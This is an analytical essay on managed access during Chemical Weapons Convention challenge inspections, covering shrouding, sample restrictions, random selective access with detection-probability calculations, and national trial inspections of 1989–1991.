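The host can use a detailed inspection plan to work out which rooms to prepare. In the scenario, the host asks for the plan as soon as possible after the briefing, with 72 hours left before the inspectors enter. If the inspectors listed every room they wanted to see, the host would have three days to clear them. The workshop advised inspectors to be specific only about the first day and to revise the plan as they learned more. In routine inspections, by contrast, the British guide says that inspectors very rarely revise the plan once they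 have started.

### Clearing the site before entry

A host that uses all the time allowed has five days between learning the location of an undeclared site and admitting the inspectors. In that time it can lock sensitive papers in safes, cover equipment, log off computers and turn off displays that show measurements. These steps hide information without removing equipment the inspectors may need to check or destroying evidence, as deleting computer files would.

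A host might also want to remove a secret device from the site. The managed access rules do not forbid this, but it could look like removing evidence, especially if a truck left soon after the host learned the location. The American checklist has managers consider whether they have moved any materials they need to tell the inspectors about. A host that disclosed the move and could show the inspectors the covered device at another site would be in a better position than one whose traffic log only showed a truck leaving.

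The host can cover some sensitive features after the inspectors arrive. During a British trial at an air force base that stored nuclear weapons, the inspectors waited outside the bunkers they had chosen while staff covered the sensitive features inside. Checks on the staff as they went in and out confirmed that they were not removing anything, which gave the inspectors evidence that the bunkers' contents had not changed.

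### Whether a host may take the full 108 hours

The Convention requires the host to provide access "as soon as possible, but in any case not later than 108 hours" after the inspectors arrive. According to Tucker's workshop, the U.S. Department of Defense considers the 108 hours an absolute right, so a host could use all of them even if it was ready sooner. The workshop's summary describes the period as both a right and a guideline, and calls the American position controversial. In the scenario, the host acts on that position by telling the inspectors at hour 36 that they will enter at hour 108.

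A fixed period has some advantages for an honest host. The host may need time to find out who owns an undeclared site, obtain a suitable map and secure confidential information, and the United States may also need a warrant. Inspectors cannot easily judge how long these steps should take, and a host that had to justify every hour could reveal what it was protecting.

The more natural reading of "as soon as possible" is that a host must let the inspectors in when it is ready, and by hour 108 even if it has good reasons for delay. The words would add nothing if every host could wait until the deadline. The host in the scenario settled the perimeter 80 hours before it opened the site, and it gives no reason for waiting. On this reading it broke its obligation, even though it met the deadline.

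The inspectors could still record the delay in their report, which must include a detailed chronology of the access they received. This gives an honest host a reason to start early if it can, but a host that is hiding chemical weapons may accept the criticism to gain three more days to clean up.

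## Shrouding, removing papers, limiting samples and restricting inspector numbers

Once the inspectors are inside, the host can protect its secrets with the measures in paragraph 48 of Part X. Except for random selective access, each measure hides something specific: papers, a screen, a machine, part of a chemical analysis, or a room that only one inspector may enter.

Small details can reveal a chemical company's secrets. The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for the U.S. Congress, warns that container labels can show the purity and supplier of raw materials. Instrument panels can show the exact temperature and pressure of a process, and residue in a valve can reveal other products the company made with the same equipment.

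An American trial inspection at a Monsanto plant in Luling, Louisiana, tested how much a spy could learn. One team member, a Monsanto chemical engineer who did not know the plant, was assigned to collect its secrets. He worked out enough about the process from the equipment and records to save a competitor significant time and money. The Office of Technology Assessment cautions that this may be a worst case, since he had two and a half days, no ordinary inspection duties and less supervision than his colleagues.

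### Papers and records

A host may remove sensitive papers from offices. Inspectors can still confirm that the offices contain no munitions or chemicals, which is enough if the accusation concerns a hidden stockpile. But if the accusation concerns production, the papers may be evidence. Tucker's workshop wanted inspectors to examine purchase orders, invoices, log books and overtime sheets to check the host's description of the site and find new leads.

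Inspectors can use such records to calculate a rough materials balance, comparing the ingredients a plant bought with the products it shipped. The Office of Technology Assessment thought companies should not have to open their most sensitive files, including those on temperatures, catalysts, customers and production yields. But it was writing mainly about routine inspections, and in a challenge inspection the yield could be the most important figure.

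Suppose a plant buys 100 tons of an ingredient that is also useful for nerve agents, and its products account for 80 tons. The other 20 tons are explained if the process normally wastes that much, but if it normally wastes only five, 15 tons are missing. Inspectors can't tell which is the case if the host withholds the yield. In the workshop's scenario, part of the evidence is a telephone call about missing ingredients, so the host could hardly answer the accusation without disclosing something about its yields.

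The host can often protect a document without withholding all of it. It might cover the price and the supplier's name on an invoice but leave the chemical, the quantity and the date visible. It can also let inspectors read papers without taking copies. In another American trial, the company installed a locked container at the plant for sensitive documents that inspectors would need again. The inspectors left with some calculations and sketches, but no confidential drawings or operating procedures.

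Companies can also keep their records on scheduled chemicals separate from the rest, so that inspectors see only the relevant ones. This makes it easier to cheat, because a company could file an incriminating purchase with the records it withholds. The Office of Technology Assessment expected that some teams might insist on seeing all production records to check that the company had separated them accurately.

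Inspectors are most likely to catch a dishonest host through gaps in its records. A log might skip several weeks, or an invoice might have no matching entry in the stock book. Inspectors can then ask for another record of the same event, such as the overtime sheet for a night shift. John Walker's advice from the British trials included using paperwork that domestic law already requires. Such safety and environmental records are useful to inspectors too, because the plant produced them for another purpose, usually before anyone made the accusation.

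### Computers and displays

A site can log off computers to protect open files and switch off displays to protect live readings. With the displays off, an inspector can still see how large a reactor is, which pipes feed it and whether it has been running recently, but not its operating temperature or pressure. A violator could use blank displays to hide the conditions for making a chemical agent, or to pass off a working production line as idle.

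Switching off displays in a working plant may also be dangerous, and the Office of Technology Assessment warns that even covering control panels could interfere with production. It suggests a piece of tape over a label or gauge may be enough. Tape leaves the rest of the panel visible, so inspectors have less reason to suspect the host.

Production logs kept only on a computer are a harder case. According to Tucker, the OPCW did not recruit experts in forensic computing in 2002, so inspectors could examine a hard disk only as far as their own skills allowed. They might therefore lose little if the host kept them away from the computer, but they would lose a lot if it also withheld the log. An honest host could log back in while the inspectors watched and open the entries they asked for. The inspectors would have good reason to be suspicious if the host refused every such request, or took a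 day to find a page that its operators used on every shift.

### When a cover is acceptable

The host can shroud an object with a cloth, box or screen to hide its shape, markings or construction. Inspectors can still see how big the object is, where it stands and what it connects to. They may be able to conclude from this that it has nothing to do with chemical weapons, because it is too small or of the wrong kind to hold anything the treaty bans.

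Cooper describes a British trial at a site that designed and produced components for nuclear weapons. In one especially sensitive building, the host covered many objects because each was considered too small to contain anything relevant to the treaty. The covers and limits on which parts of the building the inspectors could enter kept them from working out what the building was for, although one of them was a nuclear scientist. Cooper does not report who judged the size of each object, or whether the inspectors agreed.

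Whether an object is too small to hide evidence depends on the accusation. If the requesting state alleges a store of artillery shells, a box too short to hold a shell could not hide them. In the workshop's scenario, however, the United States also accuses the host of failing to declare the production of more than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals. That amount fits in a small bottle, so the same box could hide the evidence. Size is the weakest reason for excluding an object at a laboratory suspected of developing a new agent, where a few grams could matter.

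A large covered object may still be acceptable if it is clearly unsuitable for working with chemicals. A radar antenna cannot mix chemicals, for example, but the inspectors have to see enough of it to believe it is an antenna. The host could cover the sensitive face and leave the stand and cables visible. The host has more to explain if a covered machine has pipes running in and out than if it has only a power cable.

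A cheating host could use a cover much larger than the secret object and hide drums beside it, or could move something under a cover that the inspectors had already accepted. The equipment list in the workshop's scenario includes tape measures, scales and seals, which would help against both. Inspectors could compare the size of the cover with the host's description, and could seal the cover overnight if the host agreed.

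A host that refuses to let anyone measure a cover, or that covers ordinary drums and pipes, may be hiding a violation, or it may be nervous despite having nothing illegal on the site.

### Settling doubts about a covered object

If the size and kind of a covered item don't settle the inspectors' question, the host can lift part of the cover. Paragraph 50 of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* lets the host decide whether to do this, so the inspectors cannot insist on it. The paragraph also mentions covers that protect equipment from the environment, such as a tarpaulin already in place before the inspectors arrived.

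Inspectors learn more from a partly lifted shroud if the host names several corners it could safely lift and lets them choose. A host that chose the corner in advance could have cleared the space behind it and left shells at the other end.

Paragraph 50 also allows inspectors to look into a room from its entrance. This can be enough if the suspected items are large, such as rows of bombs or a production line, and the inspectors can see the whole room. It does not help much if the room has cupboards or partitions, or if the suspected item is something small, such as a flask. In the workshop's scenario, the laboratory rooms the inspectors enter are dimly lit. A host that wants a look from the doorway to count as evidence should turn on the lights and move anything that blocks the view.

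Inspectors may also be able to test a munition's contents with X-rays, ultrasound or neutron analysis while it stays covered. The inspectors who visited the British nuclear weapons store had no portable equipment for this, but Cooper thinks that with it, showing that the payloads were not chemical would have been "rather simple". An X-ray image of a nuclear weapon might expose the design that the cover protects, so the host might agree only to an instrument that gave a yes-or-no answer about the payload.

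Nuclear disarmament experts have worked on a similar problem. *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (2023), published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), describes a trial based on an imagined agreement to remove nuclear weapons from storage sites at military bases. The team designed procedures, including radiation measurements, to confirm that the inspected items were not nuclear. Like inspectors who check a covered missile for chemicals, they only needed to know that an item was not the banned weapon, not what it was.

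A negative result can rule out only what the instrument was built to detect. A test for a chemical filling would miss an empty gas shell, which the treaty also bans. Inspectors would also need to see the shell's shape or internal structure.

An OPCW decision on inspection equipment confirms that a host may also exclude instruments that do not match their approved description or lack the proper authentication. In the scenario, the inspectors' mandate is to use instruments that work from outside a container if the host refuses to provide samples. But a cheating host could use a fault in the paperwork to exclude an X-ray machine at the airport, then cover the objects that the machine would have examined. The inspectors would have a stronger case for suspicion if the host also refused to lift the covers.

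### Limiting what a sample reveals

Paragraph 48 lets a host protect a secret recipe by restricting the analysis to whether a sample contains chemicals on the treaty's three schedules or their breakdown products. The restricted test can still detect a known nerve agent.

Inspectors can analyze very few samples before they leave. At Tucker's workshop, the Technical Secretariat estimated that they could realistically analyze at most two soil or wipe samples, two or three liquid samples, and one or two waste water samples. That makes five to seven in total, while the complex in the workshop's scenario has about 50 structures. The inspectors therefore have to sample where they would learn the most.

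Inspectors also need to take samples early. Setting up and testing the laboratory takes four to six hours, and some chemicals need extra preparation before the equipment can detect them. The workshop expected results before departure only if inspectors collected the samples at least 48 hours before the inspection ended, which means within the first 36 hours. After that, they might need an extension, which the host can refuse, or a laboratory outside the site. A host could exploit this by arguing over a suspicious drum for two days before agreeing to a sample.

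Using the plant's own analytical equipment could save time, but workshop participants thought inspectors would trust the results only if they kept full control of the analysis. Otherwise, a dishonest host could tamper with the equipment or the sample.

"Blinding" software on the inspectors' equipment withholds part of the analysis. It has five levels, and the two sides negotiate which to use. At the highest level, the software reports only whether a Schedule 1 chemical is present, without naming it. The chemist cannot tell whether the match is exact or partial, or even whether the machine is working properly, so a negative result might mean that the sample is clean or that the machine has failed.

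This level reveals less than the restriction described in paragraph 48, which covers all three schedules. A factory that was making ingredients for nerve agents, but had not yet made the agents, could pass a test for Schedule 1 chemicals even if the ingredients were on Schedule 2 or 3. The team has to be careful about accepting this level because the team cannot easily switch the same machine to another level later and would need a second machine for a more detailed analysis.

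At every level, the software leaves out unlisted chemicals, so a host that had invented a new agent could offer samples freely and pass every test. The workshop concluded that inspectors who suspected a new agent would have to send the samples to an outside laboratory. If a host accused of developing one allows only the restricted test, the result would look the same whether it was guilty or innocent.

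As an alternative to blinding, the workshop recommended that inspectors offer to do all the analysis in front of the host, so the host could check how they handled the sample and the results. This would not stop a chemist from remembering a valuable formula, so a company might accept it for an ordinary product but refuse it for its most important one.

### Admitting a single inspector

In "exceptional cases," paragraph 48 allows the host to admit only individual inspectors to certain parts of the site. Fewer people then see any secrets there, and they cannot combine their expertise as easily. A chemist and an engineer who toured a new production process together might understand much more of it than either would alone. Tucker gives the example of a pilot plant, where a company tests a process before building it at full scale. One inspector checks the plant for banned weapons or activities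 while the others wait at the door.

The value of this check depends on which inspector goes in. An expert on munitions might recognize equipment for filling shells but miss a suspicious arrangement of pipes. Paragraph 48 does not specify who chooses the inspector. A host that was cheating would want the one with the least relevant knowledge, so it makes more sense for the team to choose. The host might still have a fair objection to a particular inspector, such as one who used to work for a competitor. Such objections are plausible because the Office of Technology Assessment expected many inspectors to come from the chemical industry.

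A single inspector also has no colleague to confirm what was seen. The workshop wanted a note-taker to accompany each group that dealt with the host, but a lone inspector has to look around and take notes at the same time. The rest of the team could help by preparing questions in advance and sending the inspector back in if the answers were incomplete. A host that forbade notes, allowed only a quick walk through the room or treated every laboratory as an exceptional case would probably be using the measure to prevent a proper inspection.

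### Limiting the observer

The observer represents the accusing government and, according to Tucker, does not share the inspectors' duty to keep secrets. The host does not need an exceptional reason to keep the observer out of a room that the inspectors may enter.

Such limits can still backfire. In a British practice inspection, the organizers gave the person playing the observer an intelligence mission and a list of things to find out. He pursued it so energetically that the host confined him to a small room for the whole inspection. In response, he called a press conference and angrily accused the host of trying to conceal essential information.

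The host was right that the observer was spying, but confining him gave him a complaint he could make without revealing his mission. The workshop concluded that an observer should get enough access and information to confirm that the inspectors had been thorough and professional. The host could have let him visit ordinary parts of the site under close escort and attend meetings with the inspectors, while keeping him out of the sensitive rooms.

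Isolating the observer can also deprive the inspectors of information. The workshop expected the observer to tell them in confidence what the requesting state knew, to help them decide where to look. In its scenario, the host puts the observer and the inspectors on different floors of the airport hotel, and the elevator operator does not let them visit each other. Although a host would have an obvious security reason to keep the observer out of a missile store, separating them at the hotel protects no secrets, since none of them has seen the site yet.

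### One room from opening offer to agreed access

Suppose a company is testing a new way to make a flame retardant at a pilot plant. Some of the ingredients contain phosphorus and could also be used to make nerve agents. The company's secrets are the catalyst, which speeds up the reaction, and the temperature at which it works best. Another state alleges that the plant is making a known nerve agent.

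The host first offers the inspectors a look from the doorway. It has removed the papers, switched off the displays it safely can and put a sheet over the whole production line. The inspectors can see that the room contains no munitions, but the sheet is large enough to hide any kind of chemical equipment. They tell the host that this does not answer the accusation.

The host then offers to let one inspector walk around the room, and the team chooses a chemical engineer. The host lifts the bottom of the sheet so that she can follow the pipes from the supply tanks to the drums that collect the product. She sees no sealed enclosures or special ventilation, which people working with nerve agent would normally need. Their absence is useful evidence, but reckless operators might work without them, and she still cannot see where the reaction takes place.

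After more discussion, the host removes the sheet, covers only the catalyst chamber, which is about the size of a fire extinguisher, and tapes over the temperature gauge. The chamber is too small to hide a stockpile, but the accusation is about production, and a small chamber could produce a large quantity of nerve agent over several months, so the inspectors care more about its output than its contents.

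The inspectors ask for one liquid sample from the pipe just beyond the chamber and another from a waste drum. The host agrees if the analysis covers only scheduled chemicals and their breakdown products. The inspectors accept this if the software identifies any chemical it finds, because a legitimate ingredient might also be on the schedules. The two samples use up much of what the team can analyze during the inspection, so it has to consider whether samples from other buildings would be more useful.

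The host also lets the inspectors read its purchase and production records in an office, with prices and suppliers' names covered. It gives them the yield, which is less sensitive than the catalyst, so they can check whether any ingredients are missing. If the records balance and the samples contain no nerve agent or traces of one, the inspectors have good evidence against the accusation without having learned the catalyst or the temperature.

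If the accusation concerned an unlisted agent, the inspectors would also need a full analysis of the liquid from the pipe, though the catalyst could stay covered. The host might be able to accept the analysis if it was about to start selling the flame retardant, since competitors could soon buy and analyze it.

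## Letting inspectors choose a sample of rooms or buildings

Random selective access limits how many places inspectors may enter but lets them choose which ones. British officials devised it during a program of six practice challenge inspections at government sites. A minister described the program to Parliament (Hansard 1990). Cooper traces the method to the inspectors' frustration at having to bargain for access to each building in the early trials. The two sides would still have to agree on the number of places, but the host would no longer contest each one.

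Walker (2000), in *Bioweapons protocol update*, writes that British officials pioneered managed access in 1989 and 1990 to check that Britain could tolerate intrusive inspections at its nuclear weapons sites and other sensitive defense facilities. Because the officials were thinking as hosts, the trials are better evidence that random selective access protects secrets than that it would detect cheating. Cooper describes two cases and does not mention anyone in either case hiding a mock chemical weapon for the inspectors to find.

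### Bunkers and zones

At the air force base that stored nuclear weapons, the host let the inspectors choose 20% of the visible bunkers to enter. According to Cooper, this gave the inspectors the initiative but kept them from learning the contents or capacity of the whole group. He also thought it showed them that none of the bunkers contained chemical weapons, because the host could not have predicted which ones they would choose.

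At the other site, which made nuclear weapons components, the host divided the especially sensitive building into about forty zones, some of which did not follow the internal walls. It refused unrestricted access but let the inspectors choose up to 20% of the zones, or about eight. It divided some very sensitive zones into subzones and offered access to a percentage of those. Cooper concludes that the free choice of zones "to all intents and purposes precluded" the presence of anything related to chemical weapons in any of them.

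Paragraph 48 of Part X in the final text of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host ask inspectors to choose a given percentage or number of buildings to inspect. The host can apply the same principle to the interior and contents of a sensitive building. The paragraph sets no minimum, so a host could offer one building in ten, and inspectors who wanted to see more would have to negotiate.

The method may reveal more about quantities than Cooper suggests, because inspectors can estimate a total from a random sample. If they entered eight of 40 bunkers and found nuclear weapons in four, their best guess would be that 20 bunkers held them, although 10 or 30 would also be plausible. A host that wanted to keep the size of its arsenal secret could let inspectors enter fewer bunkers, or cover empty spaces as well as weapons.

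### The chance of finding a hidden item

Cooper does not say how likely the inspectors would have been to find a chemical weapon if the host had hidden one. If they choose at random, a standard formula gives the answer:

P = 1 − C(N−k, n) / C(N, n)

N is the total number of zones, k is the number that contain something illicit, and n is the number the inspectors enter. C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n zones from N, and C(N−k, n) is the number of ways to choose n zones that contain nothing illicit. The fraction C(N−k, n)/C(N, n) is the share of possible choices that would miss everything illicit, and P is the chance that the inspectors enter at least one zone containing something illicit. The formula also works for bunkers, trucks or racks of computers.

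In the components building, N is 40 and n is 8, so 32 zones stay closed. If only one zone is illicit, the inspectors have a 20% chance of finding it, equal to the share of zones they enter. If five zones are illicit, the inspectors find nothing only if all five are among the 32 closed zones. The chance of that is 32/40 × 31/39 × 30/38 × 29/37 × 28/36, or about 31%, so they have about a 69% chance of entering at least one illicit zone.

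The table gives the chance of success for other numbers of illicit zones and for a more generous host that lets the inspectors into 14 zones.

| Illicit zones out of 40 | Chance of entering at least one with 8 choices | Chance with 14 choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 35% |
| 2 | 36% | 58% |
| 3 | 50% | 74% |
| 5 | 69% | 90% |
| 10 | 92% | 99% |

If the inspectors chose eight of the building's 40 zones to enter, they would very probably find a stockpile spread over a quarter of the building, but they would probably miss a single laboratory or pallet of shells. To have a 90% chance of finding a single illicit zone, they would have to enter 36 zones, which would leave the host with little protection.

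Subzones reduce the inspectors' chances much further. Cooper does not say what percentage of subzones the inspectors could enter, but if it was again 20%, they would find a single illicit item only 4% of the time (20% of 20%). If the host subdivided all forty zones and five of them each had one illicit subzone, the inspectors would find at least one of the five about 19% of the time, compared with 69% if they could see all of each zone they chose. Cooper has the host subdivide only some zones, but the host decides which zones are sensitive enough to subdivide, so a cheating host would put the weapon in one of those.

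### Proof and deterrence

These figures do not support Cooper's claim if he meant that what the inspectors saw ruled out chemical weapons. Suppose that before the visit they thought there was a 50% chance that one of the forty zones contained a weapon. Finding nothing in eight zones should lower their estimate only to about 44%. If they had instead suspected a stockpile spread across five zones, the same result should lower their estimate from 50% to about 23%, which is useful but still leaves a lot of doubt.

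Cooper's argument depends more on the host's willingness to make the offer. The host could not predict which zones the inspectors would choose, and a host with something to hide might not take the risk. This deterrence argument could be right even if the chance of discovery is only 20%. Suppose a government would gain G by keeping its weapons secret and lose L if inspectors found them. With a 20% chance of discovery, the risk is worth taking only if L is less than four times G, so a government that expected severe sanctions might well decide against it. With a 4% chance, the risk is worth taking unless L is more than 24 times G.

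However, this calculation can deter only a government that is still deciding whether to make or store the weapons and that expects a challenge inspection. Once inspectors arrive, a violator already has the weapons, and refusing all access would make it look guilty. If it lets them choose eight of forty zones, it has an 80% chance of hiding a single illicit zone, using a procedure that the treaty expressly allows. A guilty host might therefore make the same offer as an innocent one, so inspectors should not treat the offer as strong evidence of innocence.

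West Germany drew a more cautious conclusion from a trial at an air force ammunition depot in August 1989. Its *Report on a trial challenge inspection* (1990) found that inspectors could dispel the suspicion of chemical weapons "with a fairly high degree of certainty" without learning sensitive information, but attributed this to random checks combined with an expert assessment of "secondary indicators," or indirect signs. These can provide evidence about places the inspectors do not enter. For example, a depot that kept chemical shells in one bunker might keep protective suits and decontamination equipment in another building, and its guards might have special instructions for a leak.

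### Movement, masking and recognition

The calculated chances of detection hold only if the host moves nothing after the inspectors choose and if the inspectors recognize what they see. If the host can carry a crate out of a chosen zone and into a closed one, the inspectors have no chance of finding it. Movement is easier to prevent between separate bunkers, where inspectors can watch the doors, than inside a building, where the boundary between two zones may be only a line on a plan. Inside a building, inspectors would need to post people in the corridors or, if the host agreed, seal the closed zones.

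At the air force base, the host masked sensitive features only after the inspectors had chosen their bunkers. The host therefore did not have to mask every bunker, and the inspectors knew it had not had time to prepare the chosen ones specially. But this order also gave the host time alone in those bunkers before the inspectors entered. The checks on staff going in and out guarded against anything being removed, but they would not have stopped someone from covering a chemical bomb and leaving it where it was.

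The inspectors could reduce this risk by agreeing with the host in advance on what it may cover and how long the work should take. They could also ask for other evidence about any cover large enough to hide a munition. Alternatively, the host could mask all the bunkers before offering a choice, then let the inspectors straight into the ones they pick. This would be more work, but a host with several days between learning the location and admitting the inspectors could do much of it in that time.

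Inspectors may also enter a zone that contains an illicit item and fail to recognize it, because the host has covered it or it looks like ordinary chemical equipment. If they recognize an illicit item half the time, their chance of finding a single one among forty zones falls from 20% to 10%. If five of the zones each contain one item, the chance of finding at least one falls from 69% to about 42%.

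The host also controls the zones. If it can move everything illicit into one zone before the inspectors choose, their chance falls from 69% to 20%. They can do little about this if it happens before they arrive, but they can ask for zones of similar size, so that the host cannot put half the building into one. They can also check the list of zones against the scale map the host must give them, since they cannot choose a room that is missing from the list.

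Even with a fair list, inspectors could choose too predictably. If they always picked the largest bunkers or the ones nearest the gate, a cheating host could easily avoid discovery by hiding things in the others. Drawing numbers at random prevents this because every bunker is then equally likely to be inspected.

Random selection may work better for vehicles leaving a site. The Convention allows it as part of exit monitoring if both sides agree. Inspectors could then stop trucks at random when too many are leaving to check them all. A driver who learned of the choice only at the gate would have no chance to unload first.

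### Five laboratory rooms out of fifteen

Random selection was poorly suited to the research laboratory in Tucker's workshop scenario, where the host let the inspectors into five of 15 rooms, drawn by number. Access to a few randomly chosen rooms is meant to show that there is nothing illicit in any room, but if one of the 15 was illicit, the inspectors had only a 33% chance of entering it. With three illicit rooms, the chance was about 74%. A team developing a new chemical agent might need only one room, whereas a stockpile might fill several.

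Even these figures may be too high. The five rooms contained only fume hoods, the ventilated enclosures in which chemists handle dangerous substances. If the host had cleared the rooms before the inspectors entered the site, they would have found little to recognize. They could have asked to wipe the hoods for traces, but they could analyze very few such samples.

It is unclear from the scenario whether the high-security area that the host refused to open was one of the 15 numbered rooms. If it was, the draw had excluded what may have been the most suspicious room in the building. Otherwise, the inspectors could not have chosen it, and the 33% figure did not apply to it.

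Some participants thought this was "probably an inappropriate use" of random selective access, although the inspectors in the scenario had agreed to it. The workshop considered the method most effective for buildings or spaces that look the same from the outside and have the same basic purpose, such as a row of storage bunkers. Inspectors have no reason to prefer one bunker to another, so they lose nothing by drawing numbers. Laboratory rooms can differ in ventilation, equipment and locks, and inspectors who draw numbers cannot use these differences to decide where to look.

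Workshop participants also thought the method could be useful in nuclear weapons facilities with many rooms, where full access would reveal too much about how the weapons are made. This supports the British use of the method in the components building, but mainly as a way to protect secrets. If the zones there differed as much as laboratory rooms do, the inspectors accepted a lower chance of finding a violation in order to get in at all.

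Several participants argued that the inspectors should have walked through the whole laboratory with the doors open before choosing five rooms to inspect in detail. If this had let them rule out seven rooms as ordinary offices, choosing five of the remaining eight would have given them about a 63% chance of finding a single illicit room, nearly twice as high as with a blind draw. They might also have noticed the high-security area in time to include it among the five.

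The host would give up some secrecy, because the inspectors would see all 15 rooms, if only briefly. It would need to cover sensitive equipment in every room beforehand, including the ten they would not go on to inspect. An honest host might accept this if the secret was a machine it could cover, but it would have more reason to object if an expert could learn something from the laboratory's overall layout.

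A dishonest host could try to make the illicit room look like an office. To guard against this, the inspectors could choose three rooms that seem suspicious and two at random, which would give them a one in six chance of entering any particular room they did not suspect. They should choose as soon as the walk-through ends, while colleagues are still watching the corridors. If the host refused to open a door during the walk-through, the inspectors could demand other evidence about that room before using any of their five choices.

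## Trial inspections before the treaty was signed

While diplomats in Geneva were still arguing over challenge inspections, several governments tried them on their own sites. Officials would imagine that another state had accused a site of making or storing chemical weapons, send in a team under the draft rules, and report the results to the Conference on Disarmament. The trials tested several of the techniques now in Part X and gave negotiators practical evidence that inspectors could enter a secret site without exposing its secrets.

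Governments also ran national trial inspections, which tested the routine checks planned for declared chemical plants. West Germany held one in February 1989 at a plant that made a Schedule 2 chemical, according to its report to the Conference on Disarmament (1989). Canada held its second trial at a Merck Frosst pharmaceutical site in Quebec. That trial mainly examined how the site used a Schedule 2 chemical, according to a news chronology published with Cooper's article. Inspectors in these trials knew which chemical they were checking, whereas in a challenge inspection they may have only an accusation that the host denies. A routine trial that went smoothly is therefore weak evidence that managed access could settle an accusation at a missile base.

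Between January and August 1990, the Conference on Disarmament (1990) issued ten reports on trial challenge inspections, covering about 15 trials. The reports came from Britain, France, the Netherlands, both German states, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union. India and Yugoslavia, which had misgivings about challenge inspections, reported only routine trials. China submitted a statement of its "fundamental position" on challenge inspections. The United States, which had first demanded inspections anywhere, contributed none of the ten reports. Governments that already accepted the principle of challenge inspections thus had most of the practical experience with them.

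### Britain's six government sites

Britain claimed to be the first country to test challenge inspections in practice. In June 1989, the Foreign Office minister William Waldegrave told Parliament that he had given the Conference a paper on British trials at military facilities, according to Hansard (1989). The trials were part of a two-year program of six inspections at government-owned sites, run by the Ministry of Defence with the Foreign Office. In July 1990, the United Kingdom's *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990) analyzed the whole program.

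A defense minister later said in Hansard (1990) that the program was meant to test whether Britain could demonstrate compliance while protecting its national security, particularly at sensitive sites, and to draw lessons for the negotiations. Neither aim required the organizers to measure how often inspectors would catch a violator.

The organizers changed the procedure as they went along, introducing random selective access after bargaining over each building had gone badly in the early trials. This was a sensible way to develop a method, but it makes the method's effect hard to measure. The sites differed, and the participants may have become more skilled with practice, so random selection may not account for all of the improvement.

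The program's most important result is probably that inspectors entered bunkers that held nuclear weapons. A government that can admit inspectors there will find it hard to argue that an ordinary depot or laboratory is too secret to open at all.

The components plant was a stronger test of whether the measures protected secrets, because the team included a nuclear scientist. Cooper reports that the measures hid the building's purpose and the quantities and types of material in it. The American trial at Luling was less reassuring, because the engineer playing the spy learned valuable secrets. A working chemical process may be harder to disguise than an object under a cover, so a host can't assume measures that worked at one kind of site will work at another.

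### Six hours at a West German depot

The West German trial of August 1989 took place at an air force ammunition depot covering about 150 hectares. The depot had some 35 ammunition stores and service buildings, and also offices, accommodation and a technical area. The team consisted of two chemical weapons specialists, an expert on how depots work and two safety experts. An officer played the observer from the accusing state.

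The depot had a few days' notice. This is comparable to the final treaty, under which the host of an undeclared site can have five days between learning the location and letting the inspectors in.

The depot commander began with a briefing and handed out a site plan. The inspectors then asked questions in quick succession and watched the staff's reactions for signs that they were hiding something. The escort refused to answer questions about manpower and guards, saying these were irrelevant to the accusation. This was debatable, because special instructions for the guards could have been a sign of chemical weapons.

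Next, the team leader asked the commander to close every gate except the main one. The inspectors toured the depot by bus and marked on the plan what they wanted to see. They paid attention to staff clothing and equipment, unusual building features, the treatment of liquid waste, and any stunted vegetation. They then walked through the administrative area and made random checks at places such as the medical station, workshops and scrapyard.

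For example, a depot that stored nerve gas might keep antidotes in its medical station. According to the Federal Republic of Germany, the inspectors could make an "unexpectedly clear" assessment before they entered the ammunition area.

The team then split into two groups, which examined the repair unit, the unit that handled incoming and outgoing goods, and two ammunition stores. Some of the ammunition was in sealed containers that the inspectors could not open without damaging the seals. According to the report, the inspectors could have ruled out chemical weapons with high probability from the features of the containers and the store and from simple sampling.

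Finally, the team's ammunition experts explained how to test a closed munition by X-raying it or by using a stethoscope to detect liquid inside. The team ended the inspection after about six hours because it saw nothing more to gain. The report calls for practical trials of mobile equipment and sample analysis to find out how much time and effort these would take.

The inspectors therefore entered only about four of the depot's 35 or so storage and service buildings. If they had chosen these at random, they would have had about an 11% chance of entering any particular building, so almost all their confidence must have come from the indirect signs.

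That confidence is justified only if the signs would have looked different at a depot with chemical weapons. The inspectors could have checked this by visiting one. American forces had nerve gas weapons in West Germany, and by August 1990 faced a lawsuit over plans to ship them to the Pacific. If the medical station and waste treatment at such a depot had looked much the same as at the air force depot, they would have been poor evidence. A clear difference would still have left some doubt, because a government hiding its weapons might do without the usual safety equipment or store it elsewhere. But the visit would have tested the method at a site known to hold chemical weapons.

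### Easier sites, private plants and joint trials

France held its first practice challenge inspection on 6 and 7 June 1990, also at an ammunition depot. The chronology published with Cooper's article reports that the French described the depot as "not particularly sensitive" and the trial as exploratory. They concluded that more trials were necessary. This was reasonable, since admitting inspectors to a depot with few secrets risked little. The trial could test the schedule and the division of work, but it could not show much about protecting a nuclear weapons store.

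The Soviet Union reported a trial at a military facility in early 1990. Czechoslovakia reported two that July, one at a chemical facility and one at a military facility. The Czech and Slovak Federal Republic's *Report on a trial challenge inspection at a military facility* (1990) describes the second. East Germany ran a trial at a chemical plant and submitted two papers on inspection methods with its report.

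One East German paper covered the use of trace analysis to detect "memory effects," the residues that earlier production leaves in equipment. Such residues could be very important if a guilty host had several days to stop production and clean up. East Germany was therefore working on how to detect a violation, which was not among the British program's aims.

Britain and Germany then carried out two joint practice challenge inspections and reported on them to the Conference on Disarmament in February 1991. Joint trials can expose assumptions that officials from the same government share. These were still a limited test, because Britain and Germany were military allies and wanted challenge inspections to succeed.

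Britain also tested challenge inspections at civil chemical plants and submitted its results in June 1991, according to CBW Events' *United Kingdom and the Chemical Weapons Convention negotiations*. The host's job is more complicated at a private plant than at a military base, where the escorts and site managers work for the same government. Government escorts at a private plant have to protect a company's secrets without necessarily understanding them, and the company may care more about protecting its process than about whether its government can disprove the accusation.

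In 1993, after the treaty was complete, the Office of Technology Assessment suggested that the U.S. government use mock inspections of commercial plants to help companies prepare. It also expected governments to avoid "wasting" a challenge inspection on a declared plant that inspectors could visit routinely. If so, the trials at military sites were more relevant to real challenge inspections than those at chemical plants that would have to be declared.

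### Whether cooperation reduced suspicion

Cooper, who recommended cooperation after the British trials, thought relations would be most strained during and just after the reception and opening briefing, but could then improve as the host granted reasonable requests and gave convincing answers.

This is good advice for an honest host, but it does not show that inspectors should trust a cooperative one. The accounts of the British and West German trials do not describe any guilty hosts, so inspectors could not learn from them whether a guilty host would also be helpful. A government hiding chemical weapons would have good reason to help in small matters, especially if it expected the inspectors to leave sooner as a result.

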